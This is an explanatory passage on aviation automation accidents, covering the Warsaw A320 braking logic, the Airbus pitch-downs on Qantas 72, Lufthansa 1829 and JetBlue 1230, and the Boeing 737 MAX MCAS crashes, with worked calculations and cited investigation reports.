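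Lufthansa's manual allowed pilots to add up to 20 knots for windshear and keep the extra speed until the flare, when the pilot raises the nose just before touchdown. Airbus's manual allowed 15, and Airbus told the commission that pilots should not carry the excess to touchdown. Lufthansa's manual warned that excess speed could lengthen the landing roll by about 25 per cent, but its performance tables gave no way to calculate the landing distance with the extra 20 knots. Leyman calculated that the braking logic would work without delay up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. That was 8 knots above Airbus's limit and 3 above Lufthansa's, and he considered the 3-knot margin too small for gusty conditions.

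Leyman also modelled how far the aircraft would have travelled if one thing had been different. He estimated some of the aerodynamic figures, but his model placed the point where the aircraft slowed to 70 knots within about ten metres of the recorded position. With nothing changed, the modelled aircraft stopped 3,160 metres from the start of the runway. It stopped at 2,955 metres with the tailwind reduced to the permitted 10 knots, and at 3,035 metres without the long float. Only two of the single changes he tabulated kept the aircraft on the 2,800-metre runway. It stopped at 2,745 metres without the delay to the brakes and spoilers, and at 2,700 metres with the airspeed at 50 feet limited to 20 knots above the reference speed.

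These figures support counting the design among the causes, but they do not show that it was the main one. Leyman wrote in his discussion that different logic would have shortened the distance to 2,510 metres, but in his table that figure also assumes no aquaplaning. Changing only the logic would have stopped the aircraft just 55 metres from the end. He thought looking for a single cause was not useful, and noted that the crew might have avoided the last rise in airspeed by leaving the autothrottle on.

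Some pilots thought the aircraft deserved more of the blame. Oliver Will, an A320 pilot speaking for the German pilots' union, praised the aircraft to FlightGlobal but asked, "why build in so many traps?" The magazine gave the Warsaw accident as its example.

### Partial spoilers on one strut

The commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency means of operating the spoilers and reversers regardless of the ground conditions. It also suggested allowing more reverse thrust in an emergency than the 71 per cent engine speed available at Warsaw. Leyman understood that Lufthansa had temporarily recommended using less than full flap in extreme weather, which reduces lift after touchdown.

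Airbus changed the spoiler logic. It issued a service bulletin for a function called "phased lift dumping" on 16 January 1995, according to *Spoiler Phased Lift Dumping* (1997) from CASA, the Australian regulator. The French regulator, DGAC, made the function compulsory in August 1996 in *Activation of the spoiler function "phased lift dumping" (PLD)* (1996) and gave operators 12 months to comply. The FAA proposed a US requirement in December 1997 in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A320 and A321 Series Airplanes* (1997). Mechanics had to alter the wiring at three computers, which the FAA expected to take 17 hours and cost $1,020 per aircraft.

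This function opens the spoilers to 10 degrees, a fifth of their full travel, when one main strut has compressed and the pilot has selected reverse on at least one engine with the other at idle. The loss of lift puts more weight on the wheels, which helps the second strut compress, and the spoilers then open fully. At Warsaw the right strut compressed at once and the crew selected reverse four seconds later. If the right strut had stayed compressed, this function could have started to open the spoilers about five seconds sooner, with about 410 metres more runway left.

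The three directives mention no change to the 6,300-kilogram load or the 72-knot wheel speed, and they do not require a manual override.

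## Three Airbus pitch-downs that the crew did not command, 2008 to 2025

At Warsaw, the A320's sensors gave correct readings, and its computers held back the brakes because those readings did not meet Airbus's conditions for a landing. On three later flights, Airbus flight-control computers lowered the aircraft's nose at high altitude without a command from either pilot. On a Qantas A330 in 2008, one of three data units sent out false angles of attack. On a Lufthansa A321 in 2014, two of three angle-of-attack sensors had frozen. On a JetBlue A320 in 2025, the fault may have been in a flight-control computer, but investigators have not confirmed the cause.

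The Airbus cases are harder to explain than the weakness of Boeing's 737 MAX software, MCAS, which relied on one sensor. Airbus had fitted two or three of each part involved so that a single failure would not affect the flight path.

### Qantas 72: nose down over the Indian Ocean

Qantas flight 72 left Singapore for Perth on 7 October 2008 with 315 people on board. The A330 had three air data inertial reference units, which turn sensor signals into values such as airspeed, altitude and angle of attack. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), one of these units began sending false values at 12:40:26 local time, while the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet.

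The autopilot disconnected two seconds later and the captain took manual control. He heard warnings that the aircraft was about to stall and that it was flying too fast. The airspeed and altitude on his display were fluctuating, so he flew by the other pilot's display and the standby instruments.

At 12:42:27 the nose dropped abruptly to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The aircraft lost 150 feet in the first two seconds and 690 feet in 23 seconds. A second, weaker pitch-down followed at 12:45:08, reaching 3.5 degrees, and the aircraft lost 400 feet. The crew diverted to Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia, and landed at 13:32.

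At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were hurt, 12 of them seriously. The recorded vertical acceleration reached -0.8 g, and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 60 passengers were seated with their belts unfastened. Among the people whose position the ATSB could establish, 93 per cent of those seated without a belt were injured, compared with 31 per cent of those wearing one.

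### How a second spike got through

The A330's three flight control primary computers received an angle of attack from each air data unit and checked the values 25 times a second. For most other measurements they used the median, the middle of the three values, which a single wild reading cannot change much. Airbus did not use the median for angle of attack because sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. When the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both right-hand sensors could be wrong by a similar amount, and the computers might then reject sensor 1 even though it was the most accurate.

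Airbus therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, one from each side, and kept sensor 3 for comparison. The software followed these rules:

1. In normal operation, use the average of sensors 1 and 2, and limit how fast that value can change.
2. If sensor 1 or sensor 2 moves too far from the median of all three, hold the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If any sensor stays too far from the median for more than one second, reject its air data unit for the rest of the flight.
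4. When the 1.2 seconds are over, take the current average of the two sensors once, without comparing it with sensor 3 and without limiting the change. Then return to normal operation.

The flaw was in the last rule. In an example with invented numbers, the true angle is about 2 degrees and sensor 1's readings contain two short spikes of 50 degrees.

| Time | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Value the computer uses |
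|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | 2.0° | 2.2° | 2.1° | 2.1° (average of 1 and 2) |
| 0 s, first spike starts | 50.0° | 2.2° | 2.1° | 2.1° (held) |
| 0.3 s, first spike over | 2.0° | 2.2° | 2.1° | 2.1° (held) |
| 1.2 s, second spike present | 50.0° | 2.2° | 2.1° | 26.1° |
| 1.6 s, second spike over | 2.0° | 2.2° | 2.1° | Falling gradually from 26.1° |

At 1.2 seconds the computer averages a false reading with a true one:

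(50.0 + 2.2) ÷ 2 = 26.1

Only a spike present when the hold ended could get through. One that came and went during the hold would have had no effect, and one that began after normal operation resumed would have started a new hold. A longer fault would also have been safer, because if sensor 1's reading had stayed at 50 degrees for more than a second, the computer would have rejected that sensor's unit and averaged sensors 2 and 3 instead.

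On the real flight, the spikes reached 50.6 degrees while sensor 2 read 2.3 degrees, for an average of about 26 degrees. The A330 normally flies between 1 and 10 degrees. Airbus put these values into an engineering simulator and reproduced the recorded elevator movement by letting the second spike last until about 0.4 seconds after the hold ended.

Two software functions responded to the false angle-of-attack reading. High angle-of-attack protection, which prevents a stall, moved the elevators 4 degrees nose-down. A second function, which counters the nose's tendency to rise at high speed and high angle of attack, added 6 degrees. Together they commanded 10 degrees, close to their combined maximum. If the false reading had exceeded 30 degrees, the system would have switched to alternate law and lost high angle-of-attack protection, and the pitch-down would have been smaller.

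### What the captain's stick did

The flight recorder shows that the captain pulled back on his sidestick immediately. Airbus calculated that his input would have had no effect on the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds in the first pitch-down and about 2.8 seconds in the second. The software overrode him only briefly, but long enough to cause the injuries. After each override the aircraft responded normally, and he climbed back to 37,000 feet.

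The computers' internal checks helped to stop the pitch-downs. Each computer had two channels that calculated the same commands from readings taken at slightly different moments. During the spikes the channels' commands differed, and the first computer stopped controlling the elevators. After the second pitch-down, the same checks put the aircraft into alternate law, without high angle-of-attack protection. The ATSB thought it unlikely that more than two pitch-downs of this size could have occurred on one flight.

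The crew had little help in finding the source. Before the first pitch-down, they had a fault message for the inertial half of the faulty unit, which measures the aircraft's motion, but none for the air data half, which was supplying the angle of attack. The prescribed action was to switch the captain's attitude and heading display to another unit, but this did not stop the flight control computers from using the bad data. Qantas maintenance staff, reached by satellite telephone, noticed that the fault messages all involved the same unit, but they recommended only switching off one of the flight control computers, and the warnings continued. The crew could have turned off the unit's air data half with a button on the overhead panel. Airbus later issued a procedure for this failure and rewrote the algorithm.

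### Why Airbus's tests missed it

Airbus wrote the algorithm in 1991 and 1992, after flight tests had exposed a problem in an earlier version. Its engineers recognised that a falsely high angle-of-attack reading could make the computers lower the nose, but they did not identify repeated spikes in the data as a way this could happen. The manufacturer of the air data unit had not listed such spikes among the unit's possible failures, so the engineers had no obvious reason to test for them. The ATSB identified several features that could have prevented or reduced the problem, including a limit on how fast each reading could change and a check of angle of attack against pitch. It also noted that every extra check adds complexity, which can introduce new errors.

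The pitch-down was the only one of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its four-engined sister, the A340. This gives a rate of:

1 ÷ 28,000,000 ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour

The ATSB classed the event as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic", partly because the software had much less power to lower the nose near the ground. The certification guidance allowed hazardous failures at a rate of up to 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the ATSB concluded that the A330 was within the limit. That conclusion is reasonable, but a rate estimated from one event is very uncertain. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so its upper end is twice the limit.

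The source of the spikes was harder to explain. The unit had sometimes attached the value of one measurement to the label of another, and its built-in tests were not designed to catch this. Investigators knew of three such failures in 128 million hours of operation. The same unit failed in 2006 and on flight 72, and a different unit failed on another Qantas A330 in December 2008. The ATSB thought the trigger was unlikely to be a software bug, a hardware fault, vibration or electromagnetic interference, including interference from a naval transmitter near Learmonth.

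This left the possibility that a high-energy particle had struck a chip. Computers store numbers as ones and zeros, called bits, and a particle can flip a bit from one value to the other, which engineers call a single event upset. In eight-bit binary the number 2 is 00000010. If a particle flips the third bit from the left, the number becomes 00100010, which is 34. The strike may not damage the chip, so the computer may work normally after a restart and leave investigators with nothing to examine. The Qantas unit did work normally after a restart, but other temporary faults could also explain that. The ATSB did not have enough evidence to decide whether a particle was involved. It suspected that a hardware weakness made the affected units unusually sensitive to some rare trigger.

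### Lufthansa 1829: two sensors freeze at the same angle

The A330's algorithm had another gap. If two sensors went wrong together by a similar amount, the computers would reject the one that was still correct. Airbus had considered this double failure during development and judged it "extremely improbable".

Two sensors froze on an A320 that crashed into the Mediterranean during a check flight in November 2008, the month after the Qantas flight. AIN's *Accident A320 Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010) reports that maintenance workers at Perpignan, in France, had rinsed the aircraft without properly protecting its sensors, letting in water that later froze at altitude. French investigators mainly blamed the pilots for improvising the checks, which left them too busy to notice the jammed sensors.

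On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 carrying 109 people took off from Bilbao for Munich in rain. The German accident investigation bureau (BFU, 2015) reconstructed the flight in an interim report. Eight minutes after take-off, at about 19,500 feet and -35°C outside, angle-of-attack sensor 1 stuck, and sensor 2 stuck about a minute later. The recorded values were 4.2 and 4.6 degrees, and Airbus gave the frozen angle as about 4.5. That angle was normal for the climb, so nothing happened at first.

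The A321's protection acts when the angle of attack exceeds a threshold called AlphaProt. A pilot can raise the angle further, to a maximum called AlphaMax, by pulling the stick all the way back. Both limits fall as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound, because the wing then stalls at a smaller angle. As the aircraft sped up, the sensors' reading stayed at 4.5 degrees while AlphaProt fell towards it.

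The commander noticed that the band marking the protected speeds was rising unusually fast on his airspeed scale. The co-pilot, who was flying, reduced the rate of climb to let the aircraft accelerate. This would have been the right response if the speed had been too low, but a higher speed lowered the threshold further.

At 8:03:52 the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, usually a pilot's first step in regaining control. The threshold was then 4.2 degrees, 0.3 below the frozen reading. With the autopilot engaged, the protection would not have taken over until the reading was a full degree above the threshold. Disconnecting the autopilot removed that margin, so the protection took over at once and pitched the aircraft down.

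He had also pushed the stick forward briefly, but the nose dropped further than he wanted. Over the next 15 seconds he pulled the stick back, by up to three-quarters of its travel, but the aircraft kept descending. About 45 seconds after the autopilot went off, he told the commander that the aircraft was hardly responding, and the commander took control. The nose was 3.5 degrees down and the aircraft was descending at 4,000 feet a minute. The commander pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, some 4,000 feet below the top of the climb. Nobody was hurt.

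### Why the pilots had to keep pulling

When the protection is active, the sidestick sets a target angle of attack. If the pilot releases the stick, the target is AlphaProt, and the computers lower the nose until the measured angle falls to that value. On this flight the measured angle could not fall, so the computers kept lowering the nose.

To stop this, a pilot had to pull far enough to raise the target to the frozen reading. At the moment the autopilot went off, AlphaProt was 4.2 degrees and AlphaMax was 5.8. If the target rises evenly with the stick, which is a simplification, the required pull was:

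(4.5 − 4.2) ÷ (5.8 − 4.2) ≈ 0.19

That is about a fifth of the stick's travel. The aircraft then accelerated from Mach 0.675 to Mach 0.79, and both limits fell. Holding the aircraft level now took about two-thirds of the stick's travel. If AlphaMax had fallen below 4.5 degrees, even full back stick might not have been enough. Airbus later warned other crews of this possibility.

The pilots held the stick back for almost 54 minutes. They could not relieve the force by trimming, because the software blocks further nose-up trim while the protection is active. They could not re-engage an autopilot, and the aircraft's emergency handbook had no procedure for the situation.

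Lufthansa's technicians on the ground helped the crew by text message. At 8:11 the aircraft automatically sent them the readings from all three sensors. The crew wrote at 8:24, and again at 8:31 to say they had to pull constantly. They also reported a fault message about sensor 3, the only one that was working. The technicians suggested looking up the three angles and, if necessary, switching off the air data unit connected to sensor 3. The crew switched it off at 8:36, but nothing changed and they turned it back on.

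At 8:52 the technicians wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen, and suggested turning off both of their units, which would put the aircraft into alternate law. Five minutes later they added that turning off the second unit alone might be enough. The crew turned it off at 8:59. The computers had already rejected the unit connected to sensor 3, so they now had only one unit left. Without enough data for full protection, the system went into alternate law. The pilots could let go of the stick, and the autopilot worked again. The aircraft landed safely in Munich at 9:49.

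The flight control computers rejected sensor 3 only at 8:04:54, about a minute after the nose had dropped, so the usual description of this case, that two wrong sensors outvoted the correct one, does not explain the drop. Before rejecting it, the computers had accepted all three sensors but had used only sensors 1 and 2 in their calculations. Sensor 3's reading could have shown that something was wrong, but it could not have corrected the result.

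On 8 December 2014 Airbus told airlines that crews in this situation should switch off two of the three air data units. The European regulator, EASA, made the procedure compulsory the next day. Specialists examined the sensors at their manufacturer and found no damage or contamination that would explain the blockage. The FAA later ordered airlines to replace certain angle-of-attack sensors and test the heating on others, according to a US Department of Transportation rule. The BFU's interim report names no cause, but SKYbrary's *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* lists a manufacturer's design fault among the contributors.

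### JetBlue 1230 and the A320 recall

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet, in clear weather and smooth air, when its nose dropped. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB account reproduced on the independent website NTSB Reports (2025). For people in the cabin, the suddenness of a pitch-down matters more than the height lost, and the Lufthansa A321 had descended 40 times as far without anyone being hurt.

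*Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigation bureau BEA, describes an uncontrolled pitch-down that lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The autopilot appears to have stayed engaged. The crew diverted to Tampa. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall*, posted to a mailing list for safety engineers, Sieker (2025) used the notice to correct an early belief that the pilots had struggled with the aircraft for ten minutes. He assumed that they had begun the later descent themselves, perhaps to prepare for a precautionary landing.

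Attention soon turned to the A320's two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), either of which can take over if the other fails. The BEA thought the pitch-down had probably happened while control was switching between them. JetBlue reported a malfunction of the second ELAC and replaced it, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer*. NTSB investigators had both computers examined at their manufacturer, Thales, in France.

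On 28 November Airbus sent airlines an urgent alert, and EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives the same day. Most of the affected aircraft had to go back from ELAC software version L104 to the earlier L103+. The Greek news site Reporter.gr's *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα* reported that this would take about two hours for two-thirds of them, while hundreds of others might need new hardware. The travel blog Gate Checked reported that the problem could affect 6,000 or more of the roughly 11,300 aircraft in the A320 family. Castanet's *Airlines adopt software fix for Airbus A320* reported that American Airlines initially identified about 340 of its 480 as affected, while United had none. Directive text reprinted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* allowed airlines up to three flights, without passengers, to move an uncorrected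 aircraft to a place where mechanics could work on it.

### Radiation as a suspected cause

Airbus said publicly that its analysis of the JetBlue pitch-down had shown that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the A320's flight controls. That falls short of a finding that radiation caused the pitch-down. The NTSB was even more cautious, writing that Airbus had identified a concern with the design of the ELAC software as a "possible contributing factor". The NTSB's investigation was still open in late August 2026, and the board had not published a probable cause.

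Airbus's decision to go back to L103+ suggests it suspected that this version handles corrupted data better than L104, since particles strike a chip whichever software it is running. Airbus did not explain the difference in its public statement, so any more specific account, such as a claim that L104 lacked a particular check on stored data, is conjecture unless Airbus or the investigators publish the details. Thales said that its computer met Airbus's specifications and that it was not responsible for the software.

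Clive Dyer, a space radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, argued that the sun's radiation was too weak at the time and that cosmic rays from a distant exploded star were to blame. His view appears in RadarOnline's *Airliner Attacked From Outer Space* (2026), a tabloid article that deserves caution because it wrongly claims that the aircraft fell thousands of feet. Particles from either source could change a bit in a computer's memory, and software that tolerates such changes would help against both.

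### What the spare equipment could and could not do

Voting on sensor readings works when most of them are right. If the Qantas computers had used the median for angle of attack, as they did for most other measurements, they would have ignored the spikes. Taking sensor 3's reading as roughly the same as sensor 2's:

median(50.6, 2.3, 2.3) = 2.3

The same rule would not have helped the Lufthansa crew. The true angle can be estimated by subtracting the angle of the flight path from the pitch. At about 430 knots, a speed estimated from the recorded Mach numbers, a descent of 4,000 feet a minute is a path of about 5.3 degrees downwards. The nose was 3.5 degrees down:

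−3.5 − (−5.3) = 1.8 degrees

median(4.5, 4.5, 1.8) = 4.5

Three sensors protect an aircraft well only if they fail independently. Suppose each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given flight. The chance of two failing by coincidence is then about three times the square of that figure, or 3 in 100 million. But if one flight in a million meets icing that blocks two sensors of the same design, double failures from icing are more than 30 times as likely as coincidental ones. These figures are also invented, but they show why "extremely improbable" was a risky judgement about identical sensors flying through the same weather.

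The calculation of the true angle also suggests a better check, because it used pitch, speed and rate of descent, none of which comes from an angle-of-attack vane. The result was less than half the frozen reading. The ATSB listed a similar check, comparing pitch with angle of attack, among the possible safeguards for the A330. Designers would have to allow for gusts and manoeuvres, and a check that rejected good readings too readily could remove stall protection when a crew needed it.

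If an ELAC on the JetBlue flight was corrupting data after it had passed the checks, neither a median nor a comparison with pitch would have helped. The safeguard in that case was the second computer, which could prevent the pitch-down only by taking over before a wrong command moved the elevators. According to the BEA's preliminary account, the aircraft was back under control after four to five seconds.

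## The Boeing 737 MAX: software that kept moving the stabilizer

The flight control computers on the Qantas A330 compared readings from three angle-of-attack sensors and still accepted a false one. Boeing's 737 MAX had two such sensors, but the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could lower the plane's nose, used only one at a time. When that sensor read too high, MCAS tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down. If the pilots trimmed the stabilizer back, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

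Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board.

Two switches between the pilots' seats could turn off the stabilizer's electric motor. The crew that landed used them and left the motor off. The pilots of Lion Air 610 never used them. The Ethiopian pilots did, but then could not trim the aircraft by hand and appear to have turned the motor back on shortly before the crash. Investigators in four countries later disagreed about how much responsibility the pilots bore.

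### Why Boeing added MCAS

The MAX updates an airliner that Boeing designed in the 1960s. Its engines are larger than those of the previous version, the 737 NG, so Boeing had to mount them higher and farther forward. At high angles of attack, the new engines and their casings tended to push the nose up. As the aircraft approached a stall, the control column would have felt lighter to the pilot than American rules allow.

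MCAS corrected this by moving the stabilizer nose-down, so that the pilot had to pull harder to keep raising the nose. The FAA (2020) described its purpose as giving the column the required feel in conditions outside normal airline flying, though journalists often called it an anti-stall system. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, described MCAS as a way of making the MAX feel and pitch like the NG.

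Boeing first planned MCAS for high angles of attack at fairly high speed. That version could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and it activated only when both g-force and angle of attack were high. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall with the flaps up. Because a control surface has less effect in slower air, the engineers raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. They also dropped the g-force condition, which left angle of attack as the only measurement that could show the aircraft was near a stall. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator after the change, and Boeing kept the same severity rating.

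### The logic as certified

The FAA and the NTSB described the software that Boeing delivered to airlines. In outline, it followed these rules:

1. Become active when the autopilot is off, the flaps are fully up and the angle of attack exceeds a threshold that depends on Mach number.
2. Move the stabilizer nose-down by an amount that depends on the angle of attack and the airspeed, up to 2.5 degrees.
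3. Stop if a pilot uses the trim switch on the control wheel.
4. If the angle of attack is still too high five seconds after the pilot releases the switch, move the stabilizer nose-down again.
5. When the angle of attack falls below the threshold, return the stabilizer to its original position.

If an aircraft really was close to a stall, the angle of attack would soon fall and rule 5 would undo the movement. With a sensor stuck at a high reading, the movement was never undone, and every use of the trim switch reset MCAS so that it could activate again. Each activation could move the stabilizer up to 2.5 degrees from its current position, and Boeing had set no limit on the total.

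In the recordings from Lion Air 610, MCAS moved the stabilizer by 2.1 units in eight seconds, or about 0.25 units a second. The captain's trim switch moved it by 1.6 units in eight seconds, or 0.2 units a second. One unit is one degree, and lower numbers mean more nose-down trim.

Suppose that the aircraft is in trim at 5.5 units, that MCAS runs for ten seconds each time, and that the pilot responds each time with five seconds of nose-up trim. The stabilizer's net movement in each cycle is:

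−(0.25 × 10) + (0.2 × 5) = −1.5 units

| Activation | Before | After MCAS | After the pilot's trim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

With a five-second pause before each new activation, the stabilizer reaches zero 50 seconds after MCAS first moves it. To cancel each movement completely, the pilot would have to hold the switch for 12.5 seconds, longer than MCAS had run. The example is simplified, because the real MCAS made smaller movements at higher speeds and pilots often interrupted it before it had finished. But if a pilot stopped trimming too early each time, the stabilizer would still end every cycle further nose-down than the last.

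### Why pulling the column did not stop the trim

Earlier 737s had a switch under the cockpit floor, at the base of the control column, that cut off the electric trim when the pilot moved the column in the opposite direction. If a faulty autopilot was trimming the nose down, the pilot could stop it by pulling back, as most pilots would do anyway.

The MAX kept this switch, but Boeing disabled it while MCAS was active. MCAS was meant to work when the pilot was pulling back and the angle of attack was rising, so the switch would have turned MCAS off whenever it was needed. The same pull on the column could therefore stop the trim or have no effect on it, depending on which program was moving the stabilizer. Barshi and colleagues pointed out that the pilots could not tell which program it was, so the aircraft's behaviour would seem unpredictable to them even though its designers could predict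 it exactly.

They classed this as a mode error. It differs from the likely mistake at Strasbourg, where the captain could have read the mode on the panel. The Lion Air pilots could not have checked whether MCAS was active, because the cockpit had no indication of it and nobody had told them it existed.

The pilots at Nagoya could have stopped the trimming with the autopilot disconnect button. That button could not stop MCAS, which acts only when the autopilot is already off, so MAX pilots had to use the cutout switches. On the 737 NG, one of these switches cut off the autopilot's trim and the other cut off the pilots' electric trim, but on the MAX either switch cut off both. A MAX crew that disabled the automatic trim therefore also lost the use of the thumb switches and had to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

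### The flight that landed

Lion Air's aircraft had been showing airspeed and altitude faults since 26 October. On 28 October, engineers in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement read 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. The engineers' installation test should have revealed the error. According to the 2019 final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT), they did not detect it, and investigators could not establish whether they had done the test properly.

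Boeing had also intended every MAX to show an "AOA DISAGREE" message when the readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors differed. By mistake, the message worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. Lion Air had not bought the display, so its pilots could not have seen the message.

The aircraft left Denpasar for Jakarta that evening. The captain's stick shaker, which warns of a stall, started as the nose lifted and continued for the rest of the flight. According to Leeham News' *Indonesian authorities release preliminary Lion Air crash report*, the captain compared his instruments with the standby display, decided that his own were wrong and gave control to the first officer, who said the column was too heavy to hold back. No longer flying, the captain noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down and that the first officer's trim switch interrupted this.

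After several such movements, the captain turned off the trim motor with the cutout switches, and the trimming stopped. When he turned the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off again and left it off. The crew flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand with the wheel. An off-duty pilot was also in the cockpit.

After landing, the captain reported the disagreements in airspeed and altitude and a warning light for the column's feel system. He did not report the stick shaker, which was the clearest sign of a sensor problem, or his use of the cutout switches, which had saved the flight. The cockpit recorder on the next flight captured no discussion of the earlier trouble during the crew's briefing.

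### Lion Air 610: 21 activations and a handover

The stick shaker started again as the aircraft left Jakarta at about 6:20 the next morning, with the captain flying. Within seconds the first officer reported that the two airspeed readings disagreed, and later that the altitude readings did too. The captain asked him to carry out the emergency steps for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer did not respond. When the captain later asked for the full checklist, the first officer took more than a minute to find it. Barshi and colleagues thought stress could explain his behavior. A stall warning just above the ground signals an imminent crash, and fear reduces the working memory a person needs to solve a complicated problem.

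The flaps reached the fully up position at 6:22:33, which allowed MCAS to act. Over about ten seconds the stabilizer moved from 6.1 to 3.8 units, and the aircraft soon lost about 600 feet. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again. This kept MCAS off for almost two minutes, though he may not have known why it helped. One of the pilots then retracted the flaps, and the recorder did not pick up any conversation about it. Barshi and colleagues wrote that the flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed out.

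MCAS started again as soon as the flaps were up. For more than five minutes the captain countered it with his trim switch, usually for three to seven seconds at a time. The recorded stabilizer position stayed between 4.5 and 6.3 units, and the aircraft remained near 5,000 feet. The first officer was reading the checklist, and an air traffic controller kept giving them new headings. The captain never mentioned how often he was trimming. After 21 activations, he asked the first officer to take control.

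The first officer took over at 6:30:54 with the stabilizer at about 5.4 units. The KNKT's account of the recording gives the rest of the flight:

| Local time | Input | Stabilizer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | Automatic nose-down trim for 8 seconds | 3.4 units |
| 6:31:08 | First officer trims up for 1 second | 3.5 units |
| 6:31:15 | MCAS for about 3 seconds, then the first officer for 1 second | 2.9 units |
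| 6:31:19 | First officer trims up for 4 seconds | 3.4 units |
| 6:31:27 | MCAS for 8 seconds | 1.3 units |
| 6:31:36 | First officer trims up for 2 seconds | 1.3 units |
| 6:31:43 | MCAS for 4 seconds | 0.3 units |

Adding up the changes shows how little of the movement he reversed:

5.4 − (2.0 + 0.6 + 2.1 + 1.0) + (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.0) = 0.3

The automatic trim moved the stabilizer down by about 5.7 units, and the first officer's trim inputs moved it back by only 0.6. He was also pulling on the column, with a force that rose from 29 to 42 kilograms, but the elevator could not overcome the stabilizer. He told the captain that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was arranging a clear block of altitude with the controller, answered that it was OK. The recording ended at 6:31:54.

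### Ethiopian 302: the motor off and the wheel too stiff

The pilots of Ethiopian 302 had more information than the Lion Air crew. On 7 November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described repeated nose-down trim caused by a false angle-of-attack reading but did not name MCAS. The FAA told pilots to turn off the electric trim with the cutout switches and leave it off for the rest of the flight. They could first use the electric trim to relieve the force on the column.

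Shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one. The captain's stick shaker started, and his displays showed a lower airspeed and altitude than the first officer's. Once the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain reversed only a small part of this movement. When MCAS activated again, he reversed all of the new movement but not the remainder of the first.

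The crew then discussed the cutout switches and used them, less than a minute after MCAS had first moved the stabilizer. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the stabilizer was then at about 2.3 units, compared with 4.6 before the first activation. The captain had to keep pulling to hold the nose up. He asked the first officer to trim by hand. The first officer tried and said it was not working.

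The wheel turns the stabilizer through cables and a long screw. When the stabilizer is trimmed nose-down and the pilot is pulling the elevator the other way, the air loads on the tail resist the screw, and those loads grow with the square of speed. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft had accelerated past its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. Manuals for early 737s described a workaround in which the pilots briefly release the column to reduce the load, turn the wheel, pull up and repeat. Each release lets the aircraft dive, and this aircraft was close to the ground.

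The FAA later required Boeing to test the force needed to turn the trim wheel, and concluded that the system met its rules up to the maximum operating speed. The Ethiopian pilots were flying faster than that, so this conclusion does not establish what they could have done. The *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), from Ethiopia's EAIB, also covers tests of the wheel in a simulator and on a flight-control rig.

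About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two short nose-up movements from the pilots' electric trim, so the switches must have been on again. The captain might have recovered the aircraft if he had held his trim switch down, but he pressed it only briefly. Five seconds later, MCAS activated for the last time and the nose dropped.

### What Boeing had assumed about pilots

The NTSB took part in both investigations because Boeing is an American company, and it published its findings on certification in September 2019. Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determined how reliable the supporting equipment had to be. Under FAA guidance, a design is unacceptable if one failure can be catastrophic, so a higher rating would have made a single sensor much harder to justify.

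Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would easily recognise the movement from the turning trim wheel, the heavier column or the change in flight path, and would trim the force away at once. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would treat it as a runaway stabilizer, a failure whose procedure they had memorised, and use the cutout switches. Boeing told the NTSB that it used these assumptions on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

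Pilots had tested the assumptions in a simulator, but under easier conditions than the real failure. Boeing's engineers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would have, but did not reproduce the false sensor reading that might cause this, so the test crews had no stick shaker and no airspeed or altitude warnings. On the real flights, those alerts started before MCAS did and were cues to use the unreliable airspeed checklist, which the Lion Air first officer was still reading minutes later.

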